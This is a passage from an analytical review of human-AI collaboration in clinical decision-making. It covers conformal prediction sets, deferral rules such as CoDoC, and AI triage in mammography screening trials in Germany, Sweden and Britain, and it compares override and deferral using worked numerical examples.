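A strict system at an error level of 5% makes the person wrong on about 50 of every 1,000 cases, whatever she knows. If she would have answered half of those 50 correctly on her own, the system has caused 25 errors. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. They show how to keep it below a chosen rate using only answers that people gave without the system, again under an assumption about smaller lists. They found a trade-off between accuracy and harm in data from two studies with human participants, so the error level that gives the highest accuracy may not be acceptable in medicine.

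The restriction also keeps people from using side information when it is most valuable. If a patient has just returned from a country where a rare skin infection is common, the doctor may suspect it even though the model gives it a probability of 1%. A strict system wouldn't let her record that diagnosis. It would also be hard to reconcile with the European AI Act's rule on overriding high-risk systems.

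### The best use of a set

A person can use a calibrated probability to work out the best decision. Suppose that referring a patient carries a loss of 5, treating psoriasis correctly carries no loss, and treating a melanoma as psoriasis carries a loss of 100. The doctor should then refer the patient if the chance of melanoma is above 5%. Hullman and colleagues object that a set doesn't give her enough information to decide, because it doesn't show which of its labels are likelier. A model could give the set "psoriasis, melanoma" whether the chance of melanoma is 3%, in which case she should treat the patient for psoriasis, or 40%, in which case she should refer the patient.

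People use sets in different ways. Some of Zhang's participants decided on a label first and then checked whether the set contained it, while others looked at the set first and mainly considered the labels in it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes. One person picks the right label whenever the set contains it, and the other picks a label from the set at random. Suppose a designer can offer sets of two labels with 90% set coverage or sets of five with 98%. The first person would do better with the longer sets, which would raise their accuracy from 90% to 98%. The random guesser would do better with the shorter sets, being right 45% of the time instead of about 20%. The designer therefore needs to know how people will use the sets before choosing their size.

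One reply is that a set does determine the best decision for someone cautious enough. Hullman and colleagues describe a result by Kiyani and colleagues (2025) for a decision-maker who knows only the set and wants protection against the worst case. At error levels up to one half, this person should find the worst loss each action could bring over the labels in the set, and take the action with the smallest worst loss. In the example, the worst loss is 100 for treating psoriasis and 5 for referring, so the doctor should refer. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) goes further and derives both the best decision rule and the best sets to use with it, judged by expected loss under the worst distribution of cases that the coverage guarantee allows.

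Both results depend on whether worst-case caution is appropriate. A doctor who followed the worst-case rule would refer every patient whose set included melanoma, even those with a 3% chance of having it. That may be right for melanoma, but a clinic with few specialist appointments could do better by using the probabilities, if they are reliable. Getting reliable probabilities for many labels takes a lot of data, which is one reason to use sets.

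Hullman and colleagues don't conclude that people should avoid sets, since people often misuse probabilities too. But they warn against choosing an error level just for giving the highest accuracy, because that level may not work as well for a slightly different task or group of experts. This warning applies to the search by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, although a clinic could repeat the search when its staff changes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) acknowledges that conformal methods have had limited practical impact. It suggests that this is because predictions are rarely the end goal, and that methods should therefore control the errors of the decisions that follow from them. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) develops a framework for cases where the decision affects the outcome, as when a patient's recovery depends on the treatment the doctor picks.

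### Workload and reliance compared with deferral

Unlike deferral, offering sets of answers doesn't reduce the number of cases a person looks at. It saves time only if the person decides faster, and the evidence for that is mixed. In Cresswell's trial, people with sets were significantly faster on the names task but not on the other two. Zhang's participants took slightly longer with sets than with no prediction.

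A system could save more work by treating a single-label set as final. On Zhang's 25,000 ordinary photographs, this would automate 55.9% of cases with an error rate of 3.9%, and people would get a list of labels for each of the other 11,033. This is machine-side allocation with a shortlist for each deferred case. A strict system already comes close to it, because a person who must choose from a list of one has no choice to make, so the clinic could stop asking her.

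The system could also omit the set when it is very large, since sets of about 91 labels did not help. Babbar and colleagues (2022) combined sets with deferral, and deferring some cases made the remaining sets smaller. But their test had only 15 people per group, according to Zhang and colleagues, and Cresswell and colleagues criticise it for using hand-picked photographs.

Standard conformal sets, unlike deferral rules, can't take the expert's strengths into account. If a radiologist confuses two conditions that the model separates easily, the most useful list leaves one of them out, even if it has to include more of the other conditions. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites an algorithm that builds sets to improve human accuracy, and people did better with these than with standard sets. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple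 Experts* (2025) extends the idea to teams and identifies when several experts benefit from choosing within a set. Conformal prediction can also be used to select experts instead of labels, which is how Verma and colleagues formed their groups.

People rely heavily on sets even when they are free to ignore them. With ordinary photographs, 90% of Zhang's participants who had sets took every answer from them. With corrupted photographs, 48% still did, compared with 25% of those who saw ten answers and about 3% of those who saw one. This reliance did little harm because the sets usually contained the right label. If the cases had changed so that only 50% of the sets contained it, the same reliance would have led many people to wrong answers.

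In Cresswell's trial, people chose a label from the conformal set about as often as the sets were supposed to contain the right one. For objects, people chose from the set 95% of the time, and the sets were supposed to contain the right label 94% of the time. But these rates can match even if people don't go outside the set when it lacks the right label. In 100 photographs, about six sets would lack the right label and people would go outside the set about five times, but all five could be photographs whose set contained the right label.

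## What happened when screening programmes sorted cases by AI

Most of the evidence so far comes from recorded answers, simulated experts or paid volunteers, but in breast cancer screening, clinics have used AI to sort real patients' cases. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although only about six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. A model that recognised clearly healthy images could save much of this work, and researchers first tested the idea on mammograms that radiologists had already read.

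### Simulations with old readings

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used mammograms from the German screening programme to simulate what they call decision referral. A model gives each scan a score between 0 and 1. The system clears scans below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one and leaves the rest to a radiologist, much like Chow's rule for a yes/no question. In the main setting, about 3% of cancers in the validation data fell below the lower threshold, and about 2% of healthy scans fell above the upper one.

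The table shows results for 82,851 scans from two sites whose data the model had not seen in training.

| Who decides | Cancers flagged | Healthy scans cleared | Scans the model correctly clears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, most scans automated | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
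| Referral, most cancers flagged | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but it was better on the scans it was sure about, so the combination outperformed either alone. In a screening population, the main setting would spare about 10 healthy women in every 1,000 a false alarm from that reader and flag one more cancer for roughly every 6,400 women.

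Nobody acted on these decisions. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification, including the wrong ones. They also counted only cancers that the original screening had found, so the results don't measure how well the model detects cancers that both radiologists missed. Vara, which makes the system, funded the study.

Leibig and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds on past readings and picked one that gave good results for the AI and radiologists combined. CoDoC, a system from Google, instead compares the model with the clinician at each score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed it as an add-on for any existing model. It needs only the model's score, the clinician's answer and the true diagnosis for each past case. Dvijotham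 and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, say that a few hundred cases are typically enough.

Suppose the model would clear a scan with score s. Deferring it might catch a cancer, but it might also cause a false alarm. Let D(s) be the share of all past cancers that scored near s and that clinicians flagged, and H(s) the share of all past healthy scans that scored near s and that clinicians flagged. CoDoC defers the scan if

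λ × D(s) > (1 − λ) × H(s),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much finding cancers matters compared with clearing healthy women. For a scan that the model would flag, the rule compares the false alarms that clinicians would clear with the cancers they would miss.

For example, suppose the records contain 1,000 cancers and 100,000 healthy scans, and λ is one half. Near a score of 0.3, clinicians flagged 30 of the cancers (3%) and 600 of the healthy scans (0.6%), so CoDoC defers to the clinician. Near a score of 0.05, they flagged 2 of the cancers (0.2%) and 900 of the healthy scans (0.9%), so the model clears the scan itself. Here one cancer counts as much as 100 false alarms, because there are 100 times as many healthy scans.

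When the records contain few cancers, many different thresholds look equally good, so CoDoC smooths the counts over neighbouring scores. Smoothing performed almost the same as Leibig and colleagues' threshold search on large datasets, but better on a dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

In the invented clinic, comparing the model with clinicians at each score could leave the poor-quality scans with the model, as the best rule does. But CoDoC estimates how well clinicians will do from the score alone, so it treats two scans with the same score alike even if one shows something radiologists are good at spotting.

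The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England and counted cancers confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. Its cancer figures are therefore lower than those of Leibig and colleagues, who left out cancers that screening had missed.

| Who decides | Cancers flagged | Healthy women cleared | Human readings per scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Two readers, with a third to settle disputes | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
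| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

When CoDoC deferred cases to double reading, it matched the usual cancer detection with a third of the work. Dvijotham and colleagues report in their abstract that false positives fell by 25%, but their table implies a fall of about a fifth. They also describe CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading, but it was more accurate only for healthy women and flagged about 13 fewer of every 400 cancers. Their statistical test treated a loss in cancer detection of up to 5 percentage points as acceptable.

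Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that decide from a chest X-ray who needs a tuberculosis test, using records from about 24,000 people in Dhaka. For three of the systems, deferring some X-rays to radiologists raised the share of healthy people cleared by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, while the share of sick people flagged (the sensitivity) stayed about the same. Deferral did not improve the two best systems. The researchers then let CoDoC use up to ten separate score ranges and train on the test data, which gives close to the best result that any rule based only on the score could reach. Even that barely improved on the two systems alone. A clinic can run the same check on its own records before paying for any deferral.

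CoDoC's results are simulations on old data too, so they assume that deferral doesn't change how clinicians read.

### Germany: radiologists still read every scan

In the PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a later version of Vara's system in the German screening programme, with 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

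The system tagged scans with very low scores as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a safety net, which appeared only when a radiologist had judged a scan unsuspicious and the model rated it highly suspicious. The safety net showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists also read the scans tagged normal and made every recall decision, so this was human-side override.

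Radiologists could use the AI software or their usual software for each scan. Eisemann and colleagues counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI software.

| Measure | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

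The published, adjusted result is 17.6% more cancers found (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and no significant change in recalls. The adjustment matters a lot because the AI group's raw recall rate was higher than the control group's.

The radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing which software to use. Some read all the tagged scans with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked some viewing functions. The AI group therefore got more of the easy scans. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan.

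The new plan compares scans with the same tag and the same readers. Suppose a pair of radiologists uses the AI software for 90 of 100 tagged scans. Overlap weighting counts each of those 90 as 0.1 of a scan and each of the other 10 as 0.9, so each group has a total weight of 9. Pairs who always or never use the software get no weight, because all their scans fall in one group. As a check, Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found an effect of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. A bias of around 10% is therefore still possible, and that would be more than half of the reported gain.

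The radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other reader might have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right, because those alerts didn't lead to further tests and any missed cancer would appear only later.

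Many of the extra cancers detected were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. The adjusted detection rate for this form rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which was not statistically significant. Some women may therefore have had treatment they didn't need. Estimating how many requires follow-up data on interval cancers, which appear between two screenings.

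Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged scans. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. Radiologists found 45 of the study's 2,881 cancers in tagged scans, but some of those radiologists knew about the tag, and if it made them look less closely, the true number is higher. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged scans in the AI group (20 cancers) and 2.3 in the control group (25 cancers). The difference could plausibly be due to chance, and the two groups sent tagged scans to a consensus conference about equally often. Even so, the 45 cancers can't be assumed to include every cancer that would be missed if these scans went unread.

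### Sweden: AI sets the number of readers

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The AI therefore never cleared a woman by itself, but because of its scores, most women's scans were read by only one radiologist. The reading workload was 44% lower than with double reading.

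*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the results after two years of follow-up, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
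| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial showed that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, the margin the researchers had set in advance. This is a useful result for a method that removes 44% of the reading work. The ratio of the interval cancer rates with and without AI is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI may have reduced interval cancers by about a third or raised them by almost a fifth. The data therefore don't establish a reduction, although the announcement on ecancer describes one of 12% and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases".

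The rise in the share of cancers found at screening may also overstate the benefit to patients. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Since the researchers formed the groups at random, both should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with. Most of the other 65 are therefore probably cancers that a later screening would have found, or that would never have caused illness. Both kinds raise the measured share. Finding the first kind early may help the patient, but finding the second kind doesn't.

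### Britain: discharge without a clinician

In a British skin-cancer pathway, the AI makes some final decisions. HealthDay (2026) reported on 6 October that two hospital sites had used it for 8,391 patients with urgent referrals. The system checks that the image is suitable and of good enough quality, then classifies it, giving priority to the more dangerous diagnoses. It discharges patients whose lesions it classes as benign without a clinician looking at their images. A dermatologist assesses high-risk cases remotely. About 86% of patients consented to a decision by the AI.

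The system discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other, after exclusions. Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues, who presented the results at a conference, estimated that it saved 2,851 clinician hours compared with face-to-face appointments. The biopsy rate was 26% to 29%, against 43% for face-to-face care, but the patients on the two pathways may have differed.

False negatives were rare, according to HealthDay, and the researchers found no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up". A melanoma that the system mistook for a harmless mole might go unrecorded for months or years, because discharged patients have no appointment at which a doctor would find it. The system discharged at least about 2,100 patients, and even with complete follow-up, seeing no adverse outcomes in a group of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4 in 1,000.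 A grant from the skincare brand La Roche-Posay paid for part of the study.

### Rules that use only the score

All three deployed systems use versions of the confidence-only rule, which doesn't account for how well people do on each case. Vara set PRAIM's thresholds so that the system would tag about 60% of scans as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. MASAI used the model's top score, and the British system uses the diagnosis and its risk. The evidence that an expert-aware rule does better in medicine therefore still comes from old records.

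For breast screening, the omission may do little harm if radiologists are better on the scans in the middle. It would have done more harm with the two best tuberculosis systems, because a rule based only on the model's uncertainty would still have sent X-rays to less accurate radiologists.

The meaning of a score can also change when the manufacturer updates the model. *Performance across different versions* compares, on the same scans, two versions of the AI system used in MASAI. The version used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the older version would leave about one in eight of these cancers to a single reader, and the newer version about one in fifteen. A programme that keeps the rule but updates the software is no longer using the method the trial tested.

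### Isolating the effect of the sorting

MASAI measured the combined effect of everything that differed between its groups, including the sorting, the marks on the images and any change in how radiologists read once they knew the score. Such changes are plausible, since clinicians in the vignette experiment missed more treatments when a system withheld its predictions. To measure the sorting alone, a trial would need another group in which the AI chose the number of readers but showed them nothing.

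ScreenTrustCAD, another mammography study, hid the AI's result from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how any scan above a set AI score went to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This partly solves the verification problem, because women flagged only by the AI could also get further tests. It also lets researchers compare combinations of readers on the same women. Eisemann and colleagues cite the study's finding that the AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. But the comparison depends on radiologists reading the same way once the AI replaces one of them, and they may not.

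The invented clinic could store the AI's hidden answer on deferred scans, but doing so is of limited use in screening. If the radiologist clears a scan that the AI would have flagged, nobody runs the tests that would show which was right. To find out, the programme has to wait for interval cancers or recall some of these women anyway.

Palomba and colleagues recommend comparing cases just above and just below the threshold, which avoids hidden answers but requires a very large number of cases. In MASAI, this would mean comparing women whose scans only just scored 10 with women whose scans only just missed it. If 1% of women fell close to the cutoff on each side, and 5 in 1,000 of those had cancer, the trial would have had about three cancers on each side. Getting 100 cancers on each side would take about two million women.

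A programme that stopped reading the scans tagged normal could have radiologists check a random sample of them. At the rate in PRAIM's control group, radiologists would find two or three cancers in a sample of 10,000. The sample would show whether the model had failed badly, but finding about five cancers, double the expected number, could easily be chance.

The cleanest way to compare two sorting rules, such as a score-only rule and one like CoDoC's, is to assign women to them at random and compare interval cancers. If one rule really led to 12% fewer interval cancers, at the rates seen in MASAI, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

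## Deferral by the machine compared with override by the person

The breast screening programmes did not compare sorting by AI with having a radiologist see the AI's answer and decide every case. We can still work out the best possible performance of each arrangement, then look at how close real people come to it.

### What an ideal reader could achieve

Under human-side override, the reader should follow the model's answer unless her own evidence makes another label more probable. With only two labels, this means she should switch when the model's answer is more likely wrong than right.

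The best deferral rule picks the larger of m(x), the model's chance of being right, and q(x), the reader's, on each case, so its accuracy is

the average of max(m(x), q(x)).

Under override, let w be everything the reader has in front of her, which is the image, her side information z, and the model's answer with its confidence. Write M(w) for the highest probability that any label has given all of this. If she always picks that label, her accuracy is

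the average of M(w).

The second average is never lower than the first. The reader could copy the rejector by accepting the model's answer wherever the rejector would have kept the case and giving her own answer everywhere else. That would match the accuracy of deferral, and the best use of w is at least as accurate as any rule she could follow. Agarwal and colleagues likewise conclude that if the person is perfectly rational, a designer who cares only about accuracy would never automate a decision.

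On the faint scans of group B, the reader gains nothing from seeing the model's answer if each gives only a yes or a no and their errors are independent. Half of the 200 scans show disease. The reader is right on 90% of all 200 and the model on 80%, and these rates are the same for sick and healthy patients. They disagree on 52 scans, and the reader is right on 36 of those. She should therefore always keep her own answer, which makes her right on 180 scans, the same number as if the clinic had deferred them all to her.

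When the person and the model disagree, her answer is at least as likely to be right as the model's, however much their errors overlap. She is wrong on 10% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, so the model is right where she is wrong on at most 10% of each group. The model is wrong on 20% of each group, so she is right where it is wrong on at least 10%.

To beat 90%, she has to know how sure to be about each scan. In the earlier example, she was right on 96% of the 150 patients with older scans and 72% of the other 50. She can tell the two groups apart, although the rejector couldn't. If she keeps her own answer on the 150 and takes the model's on the 50, she gets 144 + 40 = 184 of the 200 right, or 92%.

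Across the whole clinic, an ideal reader would accept the model's answers on groups A and C and get 930 cases right, compared with 926 for the best deferral rule. But she would have to read 1,000 scans instead of 200. If a wrong diagnosis costs $2,000, the four extra right answers are worth $8,000, or $10 for each of the 800 extra readings.

The advantage is also easy to lose. If their errors are independent, she and the model disagree on about 48 of the clear scans in group A, and the model is right on 34 of those. If she kept her own answer on a random fifth of these disagreements, she would end up with four fewer right answers and do no better than deferral.

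The reader has more information about the patient than the model does, but to decide when to override it, she also needs to know how reliable she and the model are on this kind of case. That is hard for her to judge because she rarely finds out which answer was right. A clinic can estimate it from thousands of past cases that include the reader's answer, the model's answer and a diagnosis, and build the estimates into a rejector.

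### Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well professionals use an AI's predictions. They recruited 227 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely and had them assess chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probability for each disease added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. The history, which the AI did not have, included the treating doctor's reasons for the scan and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

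The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they had useful side information. Their estimates moved towards the AI's predictions. Its predictions improved their diagnoses when it was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

In the model that best fits the data, the radiologists make two mistakes. They give the AI's prediction too little weight, which is called automation neglect, and they treat it as independent of their own reading, although both come largely from the same X-ray. The second mistake can make the AI's help harmful. Agarwal and colleagues show that automation neglect alone could not, because a person who moves only part of the way towards good advice still gains from it.

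These results favour giving each case to either the radiologist or the AI. When the AI is very confident, radiologists who adjust only partly towards its answer can do worse than the AI alone. When it is unsure, they can do better without seeing its answer. Agarwal and colleagues estimated accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time for the radiologist alone, the AI alone, and the radiologist with the AI's prediction. For most cases, one of the first two options was best. They calculated that many more cases would go to radiologists with AI help if the radiologists combined the information correctly, so training might change the result.

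Accuracy in this study means agreement with five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read deferred cases as they read the cases in the experiment. One reason to doubt this is that clinicians have missed more treatments when an AI withheld its predictions.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, also found automation neglect.

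### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

In a separate experiment, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true. The participants could search the web and saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which could not search. The researchers used the results to estimate how often a person is right for each probability the AI gives, and then to predict the accuracy of other arrangements.

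| Who decides | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People, without the AI's estimate | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People, who see the AI's estimate on every statement | 73.5% |
| AI where it is confident, people elsewhere without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI where it is confident, people elsewhere with its estimate | 75.1% |

Letting people override the AI improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points over the AI alone. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about added a further 1.6 points, and showing people its estimate on the remaining cases added 0.3. In a second stage with new participants, measured accuracies were within 1.6 points of the predictions, and the arrangements with and without the estimate were statistically indistinguishable.

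People did improve on the AI when it reported a 50% chance that a statement was true, and were right 62% of the time. But when it reported less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by copying it. Many people were overconfident, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI reported certainty than when it reported 50%.

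Agarwal and colleagues attribute the fact-checkers' weak response to the AI almost entirely to this overconfidence. In the radiology study, by contrast, people gave the AI's prediction itself too little weight. Training that tells people how good the AI is would therefore do little for the fact-checkers, who needed to learn how often they were wrong themselves.

The researchers also calculated that an ideal combination of people's reported probabilities and the AI's would be about as accurate as the best arrangement in the table. In this task, even perfect override would have gained almost nothing over letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident.

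### Override in a working hospital

Radiologists may get better at using AI with more practice than an experiment allows. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an approved AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. When the AI found no embolism, they agreed 97% of the time.

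The drop could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the AI, that the software had improved, or that they were checking less carefully. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show who was right when the radiologists and the AI disagreed. Patient mortality didn't change, but many things besides the AI's advice affect mortality.

### Counting the same evidence twice

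Treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence can lead a careful person to the wrong answer. Suppose half of the clinic's patients are sick, and the reader sees a shadow on a scan that is four times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. From the shadow alone, she would put the chance of disease at 80%. The patient's notes, which the AI doesn't have, contain a test result that is six times as common in healthy people. The odds of disease are then 4 to 6, a chance of 40%, and she rightly answers "no".

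Now she also sees the AI's estimate, an 80% chance of disease. The estimate is based only on the same shadow, so it adds no new evidence. But if she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16 to 6, a chance of 73%. She answers "yes", and her chance of being right falls from 60% to 40%. Deferring the scan without showing her the AI's estimate would have prevented this.

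Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a general theory of this mistake, which they call correlation neglect. The effect of showing someone the AI's answer is the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus the loss from using it badly. If the loss is larger, the clinic should withhold the answer. The result depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

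- With little overlap, even people who neglect it benefit from the AI's answer. As the AI improves, the best arrangement changes from the person with AI help to the AI alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people worse, so it is best to withhold its answer. A stronger AI is worth showing, and a very strong one should decide alone.
- With high overlap, showing the answer is never best. Cases should go to the person alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone.

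The radiology results fit this theory fairly well, because an AI and a radiologist looking at the same X-ray share much of their information. But the fact-checkers' main mistake was not the kind the theory describes.

Low overlap also gives advice an advantage over deferral. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and a doctor should treat if its probability is above 50%. The doctor's evidence multiplies the odds of disease by 20, which raises the probability from 1% to only 17%. The AI has different evidence that is just as strong and also reaches 17%. Under deferral, the patient goes untreated whichever of them decides. With advice, the doctor can combine both sets of evidence, which raises the probability to 80%. Amin and colleagues describe the same effect for a rare disease, where the AI has laboratory patterns and the doctor has bedside observations.

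### Calibrated opinions that combine badly

Even without such mistakes, knowing how sure each party is doesn't always show whom to follow. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules that turn the probabilities given by two or more calibrated parties into one answer to a yes/no question. They prove that such a rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as the least accurate party only if it always follows the same party, except when another party is completely certain.

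An invented set of 150 scans shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Scans | AI's chance of disease | Reader's chance of disease | Scans with disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

Both the AI and the person are calibrated. For example, the AI assigns a 90% probability of disease to 100 scans, and 90 of them show disease. Each alone gets 120 of the 150 scans right, or 80%. Following whichever is more confident gets only 110 right, because the more confident one is wrong on all 20 scans where they disagree. Averaging their probabilities also gets 110 right.

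Deferral by the machine can have the same problem. If the AI answers whenever it is at least 85% confident and defers the rest, the system again gets 110 right. But a clinic with records of the diagnoses and of both the AI's and the radiologist's answers would notice that the 20 scans where the two disagree all come from healthy patients, and it could get 130 right by answering "no" on those. Peng and colleagues conclude that such joint records, or some guarantee that the parties err independently, are necessary. Learning to defer uses joint records in training, whereas a radiologist with an AI score on her screen usually has neither the records nor the guarantee.

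The exception for certainty suggests a limited form of override, in which the AI decides by default and the person steps in only against an obvious error, such as when she knows the scan belongs to another patient. Being 95% sure isn't enough for the guarantee, because a person who is right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often when the AI disagrees.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that deferral requires the rejector's estimates to be fine-grained enough to identify the cases on which each party is better. This gets harder as the person becomes more expert, and it becomes impossible when the person uses information the system can't see. The clinic's rejector had this problem with the patients who had older scans.

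### When people choose what to hand over

People can also decide which cases to give to the AI without checking its answers. A driver does this when she switches on a self-driving system, because she can't review each turn of the wheel. In image experiments by Fügener and colleagues, the classifier did better when it handed some images to people, but people did no better when they chose which images to hand to the classifier. They were willing to use it, but they misjudged which images they would get wrong. A person deciding whether to override an AI also has to judge when their own answer is likely to be wrong.

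The designer can adapt the AI to people's choices, though this may make the AI less accurate. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that books flights. The highest price worth paying depends on the kind of trip and the season, and all combinations are equally common. The traveller doesn't know the season, and the agent doesn't know the kind of trip.

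| Trip | Off-season | Peak season |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | $100 | $300 |
| Business | $500 | $700 |

A traveller who books for herself does best with a limit of $200 for personal trips and $600 for business trips, which is always $100 off the ideal limit. An agent built to be as accurate as possible over all trips uses $300 off-season and $500 in peak season, and is always $200 off. She would never use it, because her own limits are always closer. An agent built only for personal trips uses $100 off-season and $300 in peak season, which is exactly right for personal trips but $400 off for business trips. This agent is less accurate over all trips than the first, but she can give it the personal trips and book the business trips herself, which halves the average squared error compared with booking every trip herself.

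Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best agent to delegate to can outperform the agent that is most accurate alone by an arbitrarily large factor. Finding the best agent is computationally hard in general. In simulations, repeatedly retraining the agent on the cases people gave it often came close to the best agent but did not always find it. Their model assumes that the person knows which kinds of case the agent handles better than she does, but Fügener's participants had trouble with this kind of judgement.

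### Mixing deferral with advice

A system that can get extra information for an expert can also choose to give her none. The best rule in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* finds the best source of information for each expert, counting "none" as an option, and then compares the experts. If the reader misreads 10% of faint scans with no help and 13% when she sees the model's guess, the system should not show her the guess on those scans.

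Adding the option to attach advice can't raise the lowest achievable expected loss, because the system can always attach nothing. This is consistent with the radiologists' results, since the rule uses the expert's actual error rates with the advice. Estimating those rates is difficult because it requires records of the expert's answers with and without each source. Training can also select the wrong expert. In one example from the paper, one expert has an expected loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while another has an expected loss of 0.20 either way. The first is the better choice, but training with a plausible loss function selects the second, because the function penalizes the first expert for advice the system would never attach.

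Another design corrects the expert's answer after she gives it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* uses the example of a weather forecaster whose forecasts are consistently too high. Suppose they are 3 degrees too high on average and her errors vary by about 1 degree around that, for an average squared error of 10. The system's own forecast has an average squared error of 4, so it would never ask her if it had to use her answer unchanged. Subtracting 3 degrees reduces her average squared error to 1, which makes asking worthwhile if the fee is below 3. A system that is still learning the correction may get poor results at first and stop asking too early, so the method allows for its own learning errors. The method also assumes that asking doesn't change the expert's answer, which may not hold for clinicians.

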